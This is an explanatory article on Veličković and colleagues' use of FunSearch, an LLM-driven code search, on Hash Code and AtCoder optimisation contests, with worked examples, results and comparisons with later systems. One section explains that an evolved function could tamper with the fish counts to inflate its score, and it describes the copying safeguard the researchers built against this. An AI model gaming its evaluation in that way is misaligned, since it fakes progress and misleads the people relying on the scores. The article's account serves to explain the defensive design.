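# Petar Veličković on AI for competitive programming and combinatorial optimisation

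## Optimisation contests and how FunSearch was used in them

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best arrangement among a very large but finite number of possibilities, such as the order of a van's deliveries or the allocation of a hospital's night shifts. Many of these problems are NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that always finds the best answer to an NP-hard problem, and none exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Some programming contests, known as combinatorial contests, consist entirely of such problems. Entrants submit the best solution they can find, and the organisers score its quality.

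In November 2024, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, which combines human and automated work on such contests. People wrote a simple solver for each problem. FunSearch, an automated search that uses a large language model to rewrite code, then improved the one function that ranks the solver's possible next moves. On past rounds of Hash Code, Google's former team contest, the improved solvers scored in the top percentile of human teams.

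Petar Veličković, the first-named of the seven, came to computer science through programming contests. He grew up in Belgrade and went to a specialist mathematics school. In What's AI's *Google Maps Travel Time Prediction Algorithm & AI Research at Google Deepmind* (2023), he recalls that students in his region mainly discovered computer science through competitive programming. He expected to become a software engineer, but at Cambridge his supervisor, Pietro Liò, persuaded him to do his final-year project on machine learning instead of classical algorithms in biology, and the project grew into a doctorate. He also coached the Cambridge team that won the 2017 regional contest for north-western Europe. Around 2020, a post on the contest site Codeforces, signed Petar, described his new work training neural networks to reproduce the intermediate steps of classical algorithms. MERL's *Petar Veličković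 presents talk titled Amplifying Human Performance in Combinatorial Competitive Programming* (2025) announced a seminar in February 2025. By then he was a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, still working on how to align neural networks with classical computation.

In an interview on 31 August 2022 with Zeta Alpha, an AI search company, Veličković distinguished program induction, his own field, from program synthesis, or code generation. In induction, training puts a program inside the weights of a neural network. In synthesis, the network outputs a program that a machine can execute. He granted that synthesis has advantages, because people can check the code for correctness and work out how much time and memory it needs, which they can't do with a set of weights. Induction fits well with gradient descent, the usual way of training networks by many small adjustments, because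 weights, unlike blocks of code, can change by small amounts. But he acknowledged that the networks lost about half their performance on inputs larger than those in training. He expected "some kind of glorious convergence" in which each field would borrow from the other.

The 2024 work is program synthesis, in which a language model writes code and a computer runs it. The model's weights do not change. The work is hard to count as the convergence Veličković had in mind, because the model does not imitate an algorithm in its internal computation, but it did bring him back to contests.

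### Exact answers and good-enough answers

Most contests on Codeforces have exact answers. An entrant's program has to produce the right output on all the judges' tests, within time and memory limits. The engineer who co-created Hash Code points out in a newsletter issue, pnote.eu's *Hash Code*, that a submission either passes or fails. The same issue describes Hash Code as a "battle of heuristics", where a heuristic is a program that gives imperfect results.

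In late 2024, AI systems performed respectably on Codeforces but fell short of its best human entrants. That has since changed, and by September 2025 *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) described language models' "world-leading performance" in competitive programming. Veličković and colleagues thought that combinatorial contests suited the AI of late 2024 better. One reason was that these contests give partial credit. A poor program earns some points if it produces a valid solution, and a slightly better one earns slightly more. An automated search can therefore pick the better of two poor programs and build on it. Under pass-or-fail judging, both would score zero and the search would have nothing to guide it.

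Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, who invented FunSearch, write in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) that it works best where a computer can score candidates efficiently, the score measures degrees of improvement, and the user can isolate one part of a program for the search to change. They give theorem proving as an example of a poor fit, because it is unclear how to score a failed proof.

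Hash Code was also attractive because its organisers gave entrants the input files along with the problem, and a program only had to do well on those files. A search can therefore calculate exactly how many points the contest would award each candidate program. A high score is weak evidence of how well the same program would do on a new input, but the rules also allowed human teams to tune their programs to the files.

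The last reason is that even the people who set Hash Code problems don't know the best possible solutions. A correct program on Codeforces leaves nothing to improve, whereas the winning entry in a combinatorial contest, which a few people wrote in an evening, may still leave a lot of room for improvement.

### Hash Code

Engineers at Google's Paris office started Hash Code in 2014 with 200 participants and a problem about routing Google Street View's camera cars. Registrations reached 128,410 in 2021, according to pnote.eu's *Hash Code* (2024), a history by the same co-creator. Google closed the contest in February 2023, along with its other programming competitions.

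Hash Code teams had two to four members. Kelso (2018) explained in *Eight things you need to know about Hash Code 2018* that once a year all teams received the same problem at the same time in an online qualification round, that they had four hours to code, and that the top teams went on to a final. The organisers kept the round short because longer marathons appeal less to beginners. A team could submit several times during the round because, as Markowitz (2022) wrote in *Hash Code 2022 returns with a new look*, "there is no right answer".

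Meepo's *Hash Code 2022* (2022), an account by employees of a company that entered that year, describes how their team spent the four hours. Contestants had to assign contributors to projects whose roles required certain skills. Each completed project earned points, with a penalty for lateness. There were several input files of different sizes, and the organisers scored the solution to each one separately. The team took almost two hours to write a simple program that produced a valid solution for every file, and for a while it put them in the world's top ten. They spent the rest of the round refining it and finished 79th, in a contest that usually drew around 10,000 teams.

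On the way home from the office they thought of a small change, which they tried the next day. It added 61,000 points, enough for about 56th place. They concluded that next time they should adapt the program to each input file and have it calculate its own score, so that it could try many settings without anyone submitting them by hand. The DeepMind researchers later did something quite similar, with a language model supplying the changes.

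### What a scoring function does

Meepo's program was a greedy algorithm, a method that builds a solution step by step, always taking the option that looks best at the moment and never undoing a choice. The quality of the result depends heavily on the definition of "best", as a small example loosely based on the 2018 Hash Code problem about self-driving cars shows.

One car stands at point 0 on a straight road. It has 12 units of time and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. A completed ride earns one point per unit of its length, and driving without a passenger earns nothing. Three people have asked for rides, in this order: A from 6 to 9, B from 1 to 5, and C from 5 to 9.

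Suppose the algorithm takes the first ride in the list that the car can still complete, which is A. The car drives 6 units empty and 3 with its passenger, reaching position 9 at time 9. Only 3 units of time remain, and B starts 8 units away and C starts 4 away, so the car can't reach either in time and the total is 3 points.

If the car instead takes the ride with the nearest start, it takes B first. It drives one unit empty and then four that score points, reaching position 5, where C starts, at time 5. It finishes C at time 9 and has no time left for A, so the total is 8 points, the highest possible here.

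The two runs differ only in how they rank the rides. At each step the program lists the rides that are still possible, uses the scoring function to rate each one, picks the highest-rated and moves the car. The researchers' actual starting point for the 2018 problem was to take the first feasible ride, which amounts to rating them all equally.

The nearest start is no safe rule either. Give the same car a ride from 1 to 0 and another from 2 to 12. The short ride starts nearer, so the algorithm takes it, earns one point and no longer has time for the long ride, which was worth ten. A rating of

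*ride length − empty distance to its start*

gets both examples right: 8 points in the first and 10 in the second. There is no reason to think that it would be the best rating for a whole fleet and thousands of requests, where it might also matter how long the car must wait for the passenger or whether the ride ends near other customers. With three rides a person can check all six orders. Twenty rides already have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so people end up guessing at formulas and testing them. FunSearch automates the guessing as well as the testing.

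### How FunSearch works

The user supplies a first version of the function to improve and an evaluator, which runs a program and returns its score. The first version can be trivial, and in some of the original mathematical experiments it returned the same constant for every input.

FunSearch keeps a population of working programs. To produce a new one, it draws two from the population, favouring high scorers, and copies them into a prompt as version 0 and version 1 of the function, with the weaker one first. The prompt ends with the header of version 2, and the language model writes the body. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples gave better results than one, because the model can pick up patterns across them, and that further examples added little.

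The evaluator then runs the complete program with the new function. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or gives an invalid output. It adds the others to the population with their fitness, which in the contest work is the number of points a program earns on its test input. Language models often write plausible code that is wrong, which is a serious problem in many uses, but here a bad proposal wastes only the time it takes to run. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, describe the evaluator as a guard against the model's hallucinations.

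If the search built only on its current best program, it would soon be producing near-copies of that program. The original FunSearch therefore leaves the choice of examples partly to chance. It groups programs that have identical scores on every input into clusters, and picks cluster *i*, with score *s<sub>i</sub>*, with probability

*P<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>* / *T*).

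The temperature *T* sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two clusters have the scores from the car example, 3 and 8, the better one has a 73% chance of being selected at *T* = 5 and a more than 99% chance at *T* = 1. FunSearch lowers the temperature step by step as programs accumulate and then raises it again, so it alternates between exploring and refining. Within a cluster, it is more likely to choose shorter programs.

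FunSearch also runs several separate populations of programs, called "islands", so that the whole search doesn't get stuck if one population settles on a mediocre idea. Each island starts from a copy of the user's first version. Both examples in a prompt come from the same island, and the new program goes back to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worse half, and restarts each emptied island with the best program from one of the surviving islands.

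FunSearch still depends a lot on luck. The hardest of the original experiments was to find a large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, and only four of 140 runs reached the record size of 512. The method also needs many samples from the language model, on the order of a million in those experiments, which typically used 15 processes to generate code and 150 to evaluate it.

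### What changed for the contests

Veličković and colleagues made three changes to the original FunSearch, one of which was to replace the language model. The 2023 work used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, and the contest work used Gemini 1.5 Flash 002, a general-purpose model. In a December 2024 update to their article, Fawzi and Romera Paredes attributed the switch to progress in general-purpose models, which had made code-specialised ones unnecessary. The switch was perhaps a smaller step than it sounds, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already found that their results did not depend much on the exact model. They had chosen a fast model over a better one because the search needs so many samples.

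They also limited each program to 10 gigabytes of memory and 1,800 seconds of running time. Contest inputs are large, and a greedy algorithm may have to rate many options at every step; Meepo's program took several minutes on two of the 2022 files. Half an hour per candidate is generous, but it can make evaluation the slow part of the search. If every program used its full allowance, 150 evaluators would get through 7,200 programs a day and need more than four months for a million. Most candidates presumably finish much sooner, but evaluation can still take too long for a contest search to simply copy the scale of the mathematical experiments.

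The remaining change deals with problems that involve two kinds of decision. In the 2022 staffing problem, a greedy algorithm has to choose which project to start next, and then which contributor should fill each role in it. Meepo's team wrote a separate rule for each choice. They ranked projects by points per day of work, and filled each role with the least skilled person who qualified, which kept stronger people free for other projects. FunSearch evolves only one function, so the researchers gave it an extra input, a switching variable that determines whether it rates a project or a person in a role. The function has a branch for each case, so both rules evolve together and the evaluator tests them as a pair. This seems sensible, since a good way of picking projects depends on who will be free to work on them.

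### Who writes what

People write what the researchers call the backbone, the program around the scoring function. It consists of the greedy algorithm, a parser that reads the input file, and an evaluator that counts the points. The backbone was usually about 200 lines of Python, but 415 for the 2016 problem. People also write the first, simple scoring function. The search then rewrites only that function.

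The argument for such a strict division comes from the original FunSearch experiments. Romera-Paredes and colleagues concede that a fixed skeleton rules out some programs that might have been good, but they got better results with one. Without it, much of the model's work is recreating code that people already know how to write, and each extra line could contain a mistake that ruins the whole program. The code that ranks the options is usually the hardest part to devise by hand, and it is short enough for a model to rewrite in one go. Petr Mitrichev, a Google engineer and one of the world's best-known competitive programmers, praised the combination in the December 2024 update for results "that neither would achieve on their own". Later systems can rewrite much larger pieces of code, which makes his judgement harder to take for granted.

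People can revise the backbone after a search and run it again. This can help because a scoring function can use only the information that the backbone passes to it. If nobody thought to pass on the number of requests near a ride's destination, for example, the model could not easily write a function that takes it into account. Human revision also helped in the original FunSearch experiments, where the researchers read a program that the search had produced and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, which made it much smaller, and it found better constructions than the first search had.

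## The eight Hash Code rounds

Veličković and colleagues tried this combination of human backbone and automated search on every online qualification round of Hash Code, from 2015 to 2022. They treated each input file as a separate problem, with its own search and its own scoring function. For each round, they added up the points and compared the total with the human teams' scores.

The total score was in the top percentile in all eight rounds, and above the best human team in five of them (2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022). After two hours of search, which is closer to contest conditions, the scores would have earned a place in the final in all but two rounds. None of the backbones reached the top percentile or qualified for a final with only their starting functions.

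The rank needed to be in the "top percentile" depended on how many teams entered. It was first or second place in 2015, when about 230 teams entered, and roughly the top hundred in a year with 10,000 teams.

The best people stayed ahead of the search in three rounds, which were about delivery drones (2016), YouTube videos (2017) and photo slideshows (2019). There is no obvious link with how hard people found the problems. According to pnote.eu, the 2016 problem was so challenging that the organisers deliberately made the 2017 one easier to understand, and the number of submissions tripled.

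The researchers describe three inputs in detail, one each from 2015, 2018 and 2021:

| Input | Starting function | After two hours | End of search | Share of gain in first two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, servers | 348 | 405 | 413 | 88% |
| 2018, "metropolis" | 3,528,556 | 11,739,630 | 12,296,845 | 94% |
| 2021, "forever jammed" | 1,019,868 | 1,463,336 | 1,465,888 | 99% |

Most of the gain came early in each case, but the last column depends heavily on how bad the starting function was. The late gains could also matter more than their size suggests. In 2015, the last eight points made the difference between second and first place.

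### 2015: servers in a data centre

The task was to place servers in the rows of a data centre and assign each one to a pool. As Google's *Optimisation d'un centre de données* (2015) explains, the servers in a row may share equipment such as a power supply, so a single fault can take out the whole row. A pool's guaranteed capacity is what it has left if its worst row fails. If *c<sub>i,r</sub>* is the capacity that pool *i* has in row *r*, then

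*g<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *c<sub>i,r</sub>* − max<sub>*r*</sub> *c<sub>i,r</sub>*

and the score is the smallest *g<sub>i</sub>* of any pool. One neglected pool therefore ruins an otherwise good arrangement.

The backbone first cycles through the rows, putting a server into each free space, and then assigns the servers to pools. The starting function, which scored 348, rated servers by capacity per slot. For each server, it then chose the pool with the least capacity outside that server's row, which is the capacity the pool would keep if the row failed.

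Two hours later, after a chain of 15 changes by the language model, the function scored 405. It looks forbidding, but many of its terms are tiny. One bonus, for example, is multiplied by 0.015 and later divided by 1,000. Its calculation also includes a test of whether a row's number equals a pool's number, which means nothing in this task. Without the tiny terms, the rule for a server in row *r* is to choose the pool with the smallest

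*g<sub>i</sub>* + *c<sub>i,r</sub>*.

In other words, it favours pools that are weak in their own worst case and have little in this row already.

Suppose pool X has 30 units of capacity in row 1 and 10 in row 2, pool Y has 15 in each, and a server with 10 units in row 3 has yet to be assigned. The starting function compares the pools' total capacities, 40 and 30, and gives the server to Y. But X would keep only 10 units if row 1 failed, so the score stays at 10. The evolved rule compares the capacity each pool would keep after its worst row failure, 10 and 15, and gives the server to X, which raises the score to 15.

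The rule for choosing servers changed too. It became

*capacity / size* × (2 + 2 × *size* / 3),

which equals twice the capacity per slot plus two thirds of the total capacity. Large servers therefore get an advantage. A two-slot server with 20 units offers more per slot than a four-slot server with 38, but the new formula rates the larger one higher, at about 44 against 33.

A human team had very similar ideas during the contest. *Google Hash Code 2014*, a page that the blogger a3nm (2015) published the day after the round, describes the strategy that the team ENS Ulm 1 coded in its first hour. The strategy assigned each server to the pool with the lowest guaranteed capacity, tried the rows where that pool had the least capacity first, and placed larger servers first when there were ties. A simplified version of under 100 lines scored 388, and the team finished with 400.

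So a good team could find the main ideas of the two-hour function in an hour. The team's solver was built differently, so the comparison is rough, but the search's advantage here probably came more from tuning than from insight. The human teams also differed in how well they tuned their solutions. a3nm recalls that ENS Ulm 1 led for almost two hours before losing to teams that had started with worse solutions and improved them more effectively.

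The function that eventually scored 413 is heavily tuned to one list of servers. If a server offers more than 7.5 units of capacity per slot, the function multiplies its rating by five, and above 7.95 it multiplies the result by another eleven. Servers of more than 125 slots get a rating of −100, which almost rules them out, and some pool assignments get −10,000. There is no reason to expect these thresholds to suit another data centre.

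According to pnote.eu, the contest's scoring system broke down under the load that evening, so teams had to submit their solutions through an online form, and the organisers scored them the next day. Teams could still calculate their own scores because they had the input and the formula, but some of the human scores may be a few points lower because of the breakdown.

### 2018: self-driving cars

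The "metropolis" input is a larger version of the three-ride example. Each ride has a start and an end point, an earliest start time and a latest finish time. A ride that finishes on time earns points, with a bonus if it begins at its earliest start time. The backbone keeps a queue of cars, takes whichever becomes free first, and uses the evolved function to choose that car's next ride.

The starting function took the first ride on the list that the car could finish on time and whose passenger it would reach no earlier than the earliest start time. The second condition was a mistake, or at least a very crude simplification, because a car that arrives early can wait.

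Suppose a car needs 10 units of time to reach a passenger whose ride can't begin before time 20, lasts 15 units and has to end by time 60. The starting function rejects this ride, even though the car could wait from time 10 to time 20, finish at 35 and collect the bonus for a punctual start. The condition makes that bonus almost unobtainable, since a car can earn it only by arriving at the exact moment the ride opens.

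The two-hour function accounts for waiting time. It also checks the whole list and takes the ride that can begin soonest, instead of the first acceptable one. It is about ten lines long, and any programmer can read it. The score rose from 3.5 million to 11.7 million.

This is the most striking number of the three cases but the least impressive improvement, because a contestant would probably have noticed the unnecessary condition within minutes of seeing the score. The function that the researchers print also contains both changes, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. An automated search that can repair a careless first draft is still useful, especially in a four-hour contest, but tripling a score this way is not evidence of discovering a good heuristic.

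The later gain was only 4.7%, but it was harder to find and more valuable. With it, the total score across the 2018 inputs was generally high enough to beat the winning team. The function had grown to several dozen lines containing a strange mixture of rules. It subtracts 200 points for each unit of time before the pickup, so it still strongly prefers rides that can begin soon. It subtracts 15 points per unit of distance to the passenger twice, in separate places, and then adds back 0.075. Rides longer than 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 units trigger separate penalties, which add up to 11,000 points for rides over 7,000. It also has special rules for times before 3,600, after 20,900 and from 39,480 on.

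Some of the language model's code does not do what it was apparently meant to do. According to a comment, the rides will be in descending order of distance, but the code sorts them by their position in the list, which reverses them. A penalty "for driving far in the late night and early morning" therefore applies to whichever ride comes last in the original list. Another line was evidently meant to add 2,000 points for short rides, but it has two equals signs where it needed one, so Python compares two numbers and discards the result.

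FunSearch doesn't select against such mistakes unless they lower the score, and one that looks harmful might even raise the score on this particular input. People can read the resulting code, but they can't quickly tell why it works.

### 2021: traffic lights

The 2021 round is easier to learn from. The input described a city of one-way streets and cars with fixed routes. At each intersection, only one incoming street could have a green light at a time, and one waiting car passed per time step. Contestants chose the order of the green lights and how long each lasted. Each car that finished its route in time earned points, and earlier finishes earned more.

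Much of the algorithm here is in the human-written backbone. It first simulates the traffic with every green light lasting one step. When a car reaches an intersection from a street that has no place in the order yet, the backbone calls the scoring function to choose one, and if that place is taken, it uses the next free one. It then calls the scoring function for the durations and runs a second simulation. If none of the cars that use a street finish, the backbone keeps that street's light red throughout so that those cars don't block the others.

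The starting function always returned place 0 and a duration of 1. Because of the rule about occupied places, this put the streets in the order cars first reached them, which is quite sensible. It scored just over a million points.

Within two hours, and after more than 20 successive changes, the search had raised that by 43%. The new green-light duration, rounded down, was

(*N*<sub>cars</sub> × *N*<sub>streets</sub> / 1000 + 0.1) × ln(*N*<sub>cars</sub> + 1) + 1,

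where *N*<sub>cars</sub> is the number of cars that use the street over the whole simulation and *N*<sub>streets</sub> the number of streets entering the intersection. At an intersection with five incoming streets, a street with 10 cars gets one step of green, a street with 100 gets three, and a street with 1,000 gets 36.

Both parts make sense because busy streets need more time, and where many streets share an intersection, more cars build up while the other streets have their turn. The number of cars appears outside the logarithm as well as inside it, so on a busy street ten times the traffic gets somewhat more than ten times the green light. The researchers' statement that the duration grows logarithmically with congestion is therefore true only of quiet streets, where the 0.1 dominates.

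After that the search added only 2,552 points, or 0.17%, by capping the duration at 1,000 steps and changing the order of the lights. The two-hour version moved a street's requested place back only if the street had at least 500 cars, while the final version starts at 200 cars and moves the place back two at a time. The researchers tentatively suggest that letting quiet streets go first gives cars time to queue on the busy ones, which then make full use of their long green lights. Together with the functions for the other inputs, the final version gave a comfortable first place.

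### Had the model seen the answers?

Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 came out long after these contests, so it might have reproduced good solutions from its training data instead of finding them. When Google closed its contests, it put their problem statements, analyses, inputs and outputs in a public GitHub archive (Google, 2023). The ENS Ulm 1 code had been online since March 2015.

Veličković and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the model was reciting published solutions. They gave it only the backbone code and earlier scoring functions, with no description of the contest task. The backbones were new, so no published solution would fit into them unchanged. The model also didn't produce an excellent function at once, as it might have if it were reciting, and most of the best functions needed a chain of at least 10 to 30 improvements.

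It is hard to believe that anyone had published the final functions before. But it is easier to rule out that the model copied a whole program than that it remembered an idea. Code that mentions servers, pools and rows, or rides with an earliest start and a latest finish, strongly hints at which contest it comes from. A model could recognise the problem, recall roughly what people had done, and still need many attempts to make it work in an unfamiliar backbone.

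It is difficult to tell from the 2015 result whether the model remembered the published human strategy. The two-hour function and that strategy both favour pools with a low guaranteed capacity, but the contest scores guaranteed capacity, so any competent programmer would think of using it. A problem published after the model's release is a better test, and the researchers ran such a test on an AtCoder contest.

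The search fitted its functions to the visible input files, as the rules allowed, so nobody knows how well they would do on other inputs. The green-light formula might work well for a city with different traffic, or it might need a constant other than 1/1000. The "metropolis" function seems much less likely to work on other inputs because it has special rules for particular times.

### What the two hours include

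The researchers' two hours cover only the search. They wrote the backbones outside a contest, years after the problems had appeared. In a real four-hour round, a team would also have to read the task, choose a suitable greedy algorithm and get it working before the search could begin. Meepo's team needed almost two hours for its first complete program, so a two-hour search could just about fit in the time left. If the backbone turned out to be poor, there would be little time to write another.

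The search also needed many machines working in parallel, because it went through about 10,500 programs in two hours, or one every 0.7 seconds, and a single program could run for up to half an hour. With 150 evaluators, the typical number in the original FunSearch experiments, each program could take an average of 103 seconds. Each input had its own search, so a team would have to run several searches at once to finish them all in two hours.

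Hash Code's first invitation allowed entrants to use the "tools of your choice", so a team with this much computing power might not have broken any rule, but it would have had a large advantage over people with laptops. The results compare human teams with different people who had a language model, far more machines and no contest time limit. They don't include what those people could have scored without the search.

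### Two reactions from the contest world

Petr Mitrichev and Przemek Pietrzkiewicz, the engineer who co-created Hash Code, reviewed the paper before its release. Both knew the contests well, but they also had ties to Google, where Mitrichev worked and Pietrzkiewicz had led the contest's engineering team.

In the Codeforces post *Using LLMs in heuristic/marathon/optimization contests* (2024), Mitrichev, writing as Petr, was most impressed that the researchers' solvers used no simulated annealing, and used local search on only one input of one problem. On every other input, they kept the greedy algorithm's first answer. Strong entrants in such contests often start with a complete solution and improve it by local search, which makes small changes and keeps those that help. Simulated annealing is a common variant that sometimes also accepts a worse solution, to avoid getting stuck. Mitrichev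 concluded that the researchers' approach had room to improve.

The 2015 round gives some support for this. ENS Ulm 1 gained its last point, from 399 to 400, by trying random swaps, and thought that the teams above it had used similar methods much better. A greedy solver with an evolved scoring function beat nearly all of those teams without such swaps. Swaps might not have added much to its score of 413, because a very good solution leaves fewer easy improvements.

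Pietrzkiewicz asked in the pnote.eu newsletter whether this was a "Deep Blue moment", after the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The answer was "Kind of. Not quite." Kasparov had played a live match, but Hash Code had closed before the researchers could enter it. The result also applied only to contests of heuristics, not to those with exact answers. Later progress in AI has removed the second reservation, but later systems still cannot enter a live Hash Code round.

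## The AtCoder fishing problem and what the language model contributes

The AtCoder experiment addresses two doubts about the Hash Code results: whether the language model had seen the problems before, and whether the evolved functions would work on inputs other than those they were evolved on. AtCoder held its Heuristic Contest 039 on 10 November 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 was already out, so the problem can't have been in the model's training data. AtCoder also kept the test inputs hidden. Entrants knew how it generated them and could make as many similar ones as they liked, but they couldn't tune a program to the inputs used for scoring. Hash Code teams submitted only their solutions, which they could compute on any machine, whereas AtCoder entrants had to submit code that ran on AtCoder's computers.

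The task was about fishing with a net. The input is a map with two kinds of points, mackerel and sardines, and the entrant draws a polygon with only horizontal and vertical sides. A polygon that encloses *m* mackerel and *s* sardines scores

max(0, *m* − *s* + 1).

The net has a limited number of corners and a limited perimeter, so it can't wind around each mackerel separately. The fish come in clusters because the generator draws their positions from several overlapping bell-shaped distributions with random centres and widths.

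### Growing a net

The human-written backbone divides the map into square cells and builds the net from whole cells. It rates every cell, starts a region from the best one, and keeps adding the highest-rated cell that touches the region. If the region closes around a hole, the backbone adds the enclosed cells too. After each addition, it traces the outline, checks it against the limits, and saves the best valid polygon so far, so that polygon isn't lost if later additions make the region worse.

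The starting function rated a cell by the number of mackerel minus the number of sardines. Veličković and colleagues evolved it on a tuning set of 150 inputs they generated by the published procedure, running separate searches for different cell sizes. The best function came from the search with cells 2,000 units wide, which make a grid of about 50 by 50. It weighs each sardine 1.3 times as heavily as a mackerel and contains three ideas that were not in the starting function.

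One is a bonus for cells near the centre of the map. It falls to a tenth of its full size three cells from the centre, so it can matter only in the middle.

The function also takes a weighted average over the surrounding cells, up to 15 away in each direction, with nearer cells counting more, which suits clustered fish. For example, one candidate cell might hold three mackerel and a sardine with no fish beyond it, while another holds one of each but borders a dense shoal of mackerel. The starting function scores the first cell 2 and the second 0, but the average can draw the region towards the shoal.

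Finally, the function favours cells with more neighbours already in the region, because adding them takes less net. Adding a cell of width *N* that touches *k* cells of the region changes the length of the outline by (4 − 2*k*)*N*. If cells are 2,000 units wide, a cell that touches the region on one side lengthens the outline by 4,000 units, one that fits into a corner leaves the length unchanged, and one that fills a notch shortens it by 4,000.

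These ideas make more sense than the thresholds in the final Hash Code functions. Much of the difference probably comes from the tuning set of 150 inputs, because a rule that helps on one input and hurts on the other 149 is discarded.

### Why the backbone protects its data

The evolved function needs the number of fish in each cell and the cells already in the region as input. If it receives these as Python lists, it can also change them. A function that set all the sardine counts to zero would make the backbone calculate a huge catch without improving the net. FunSearch would then rank this program first and give it to the language model as an example to build on. This could happen without the model trying to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores highest, even if the score comes from a careless line that overwrites a count.

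Veličković and colleagues therefore wrote the backbone so that it gives the function copies of these data and counts the catch from the originals. Copying slows the program, and they removed it for the final evaluation, when the function was no longer changing. Copying guards against tampering with the data but not against overfitting, where a function scores well on the tuning inputs without tampering but does worse on other inputs.

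### The estimated rank

The evolved function scored 541,173 on the tuning set. To estimate its score on unseen inputs, the researchers generated 1,500 new ones, ran the solver on each with four cell sizes, and kept the best polygon. The mean score was 3,521.9 and the standard deviation 424.4. The contest used 150 inputs, so an approximate 95% interval for the total is

150 × 3,521.9 ± 2 × √150 × 424.4 ≈ 528,285 ± 10,397.

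In the actual standings, that range runs from 9th to 17th place.

The tuning score is above this interval, even though it came from a single cell size. So there was some overfitting, but the average fell by only 2.4% on new inputs.

The range of places is less reliable because it compares human scores on the 150 contest inputs with the solver's likely scores on other sets of 150. If a set contained well-separated shoals, everyone would catch more, but the calculation holds the human scores fixed. Much of the ±10,397 may therefore have little to do with rank, and the estimate could be off in either direction if the contest inputs were unusually easy or hard. Running the solver on the contest inputs would have settled this. AtCoder scores programs after a contest has ended, which later researchers found useful, but Veličković and colleagues report no submission.

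They also report no running time under contest conditions, which is a bigger gap. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) gives the limit as two seconds. On a 50-by-50 grid, rating every cell once with the evolved function means looking at surrounding cells about 1.7 million times and checking four neighbours each time, all before the region starts to grow. The final solver does this for four cell sizes. That looks far too slow for ordinary Python, though a C++ version might manage it.

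*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that ran in about 1.98 seconds against a time limit of 2 seconds, then scored zero because a few test cases took slightly too long in the final evaluation. So while the 9th-to-17th estimate is reasonable for the quality of the polygons, it's unclear whether the solver could have earned that place in the contest.

### Later systems on the same problem

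ALE-Bench, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI together with AtCoder, tests AI on 40 past AtCoder contests. Imajuku and colleagues built a system for it, ALE-Agent, that doesn't need a human-written backbone. ALE-Agent uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a complete C++ program from the problem statement. It tests programs on 50 inputs, picks a promising one, and has Gemini write 30 different revisions of it. Some prompts suggest standard techniques such as simulated annealing. In four hours the agent produced about 1,000 programs per problem. Its fishing program used simulated annealing, and when the researchers submitted it to AtCoder after the contest, its score matched fifth place.

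ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) present in *ShinkaEvolve*, is closer to FunSearch but tries to get by with far fewer programs. It compares new code with existing programs and can reject near-copies before running them. It also learns during the search which of several language models makes the most useful changes. One of its rules for choosing the next program to modify gives each program the weight

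σ(*λ*(*F* − *F*<sub>med</sub>)) / (1 + *n*),

where *F* is the program's fitness, *F*<sub>med</sub> the median fitness, *n* the number of offspring it already has, and *λ* the strength of the preference for high scores. The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. A program with four offspring therefore gets a fifth of the weight of an equally good one with none.

For the AtCoder problems, Lange and colleagues started from ALE-Agent's best programs and ran 50 generations. The average gain over ten problems was about 2.3%, mostly from changes that stayed close to the starting program. On the fishing problem the gain was 1.3%, enough to move from fifth place to second.

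TTT-Discover, the system of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also began with ALE-Agent's program, but it trains the language model during the search. At each of 50 steps, the open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 programs, and reinforcement learning then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring programs more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score. TTT-Discover instead maximises

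log E[exp(*βR*)],

where *R* is a program's score and E the average over the programs that the model might write. With a small *β* this is much like maximising the average, while a large *β* gives most of the weight to the best programs. That suits a contest, in which 511 bad programs don't matter if the 512th is excellent. The researchers put the cost of a typical run at about $500.

The scores below for the later systems are those that Yuksekgonul and colleagues list. All the placings are retrospective.

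| System | What the search changes | Starting point | Language model | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function | Human backbone | Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 | 528,285 (estimate) | 9th–17th |
| ALE-Agent | Whole program | Problem statement | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 550,647 | 5th |
| ShinkaEvolve | Whole program | ALE-Agent's program | Mix of GPT, Gemini and Claude models | 558,026 | 2nd |
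| TTT-Discover | Whole program and the model's weights | ALE-Agent's program | gpt-oss-120b | 567,062 | 1st |

TTT-Discover beat the best human entrant's score of 566,997 by 65 points, or about 0.01%. A lead that small is little evidence of which program is better in general, but TTT-Discover's score did come from AtCoder's own tests.

Memory could partly explain some of these systems' results on this problem. ALE-Agent's model, Gemini 2.5, has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, two months after the contest, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), so its training data could have included discussions of the problem. The two later systems inherited ALE-Agent's program. Imajuku and colleagues looked for signs of such contamination across many contests and found no notable drop in performance on problems released after the models' cutoffs.

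The biggest rise in the table, about 22,000 points, is between FunSearch and ALE-Agent. ALE-Agent had a newer model, let it write the whole program, and used simulated annealing instead of a purely greedy method. Mitrichev had identified the lack of annealing as something to improve in the Hash Code solvers. Annealing may account for much of the rise, but these results alone can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

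### Selection or just more samples?

If a model writes thousands of programs, some will be good by luck. Researchers can find out what a search adds by giving the same model the same number of attempts without letting it build on earlier ones.

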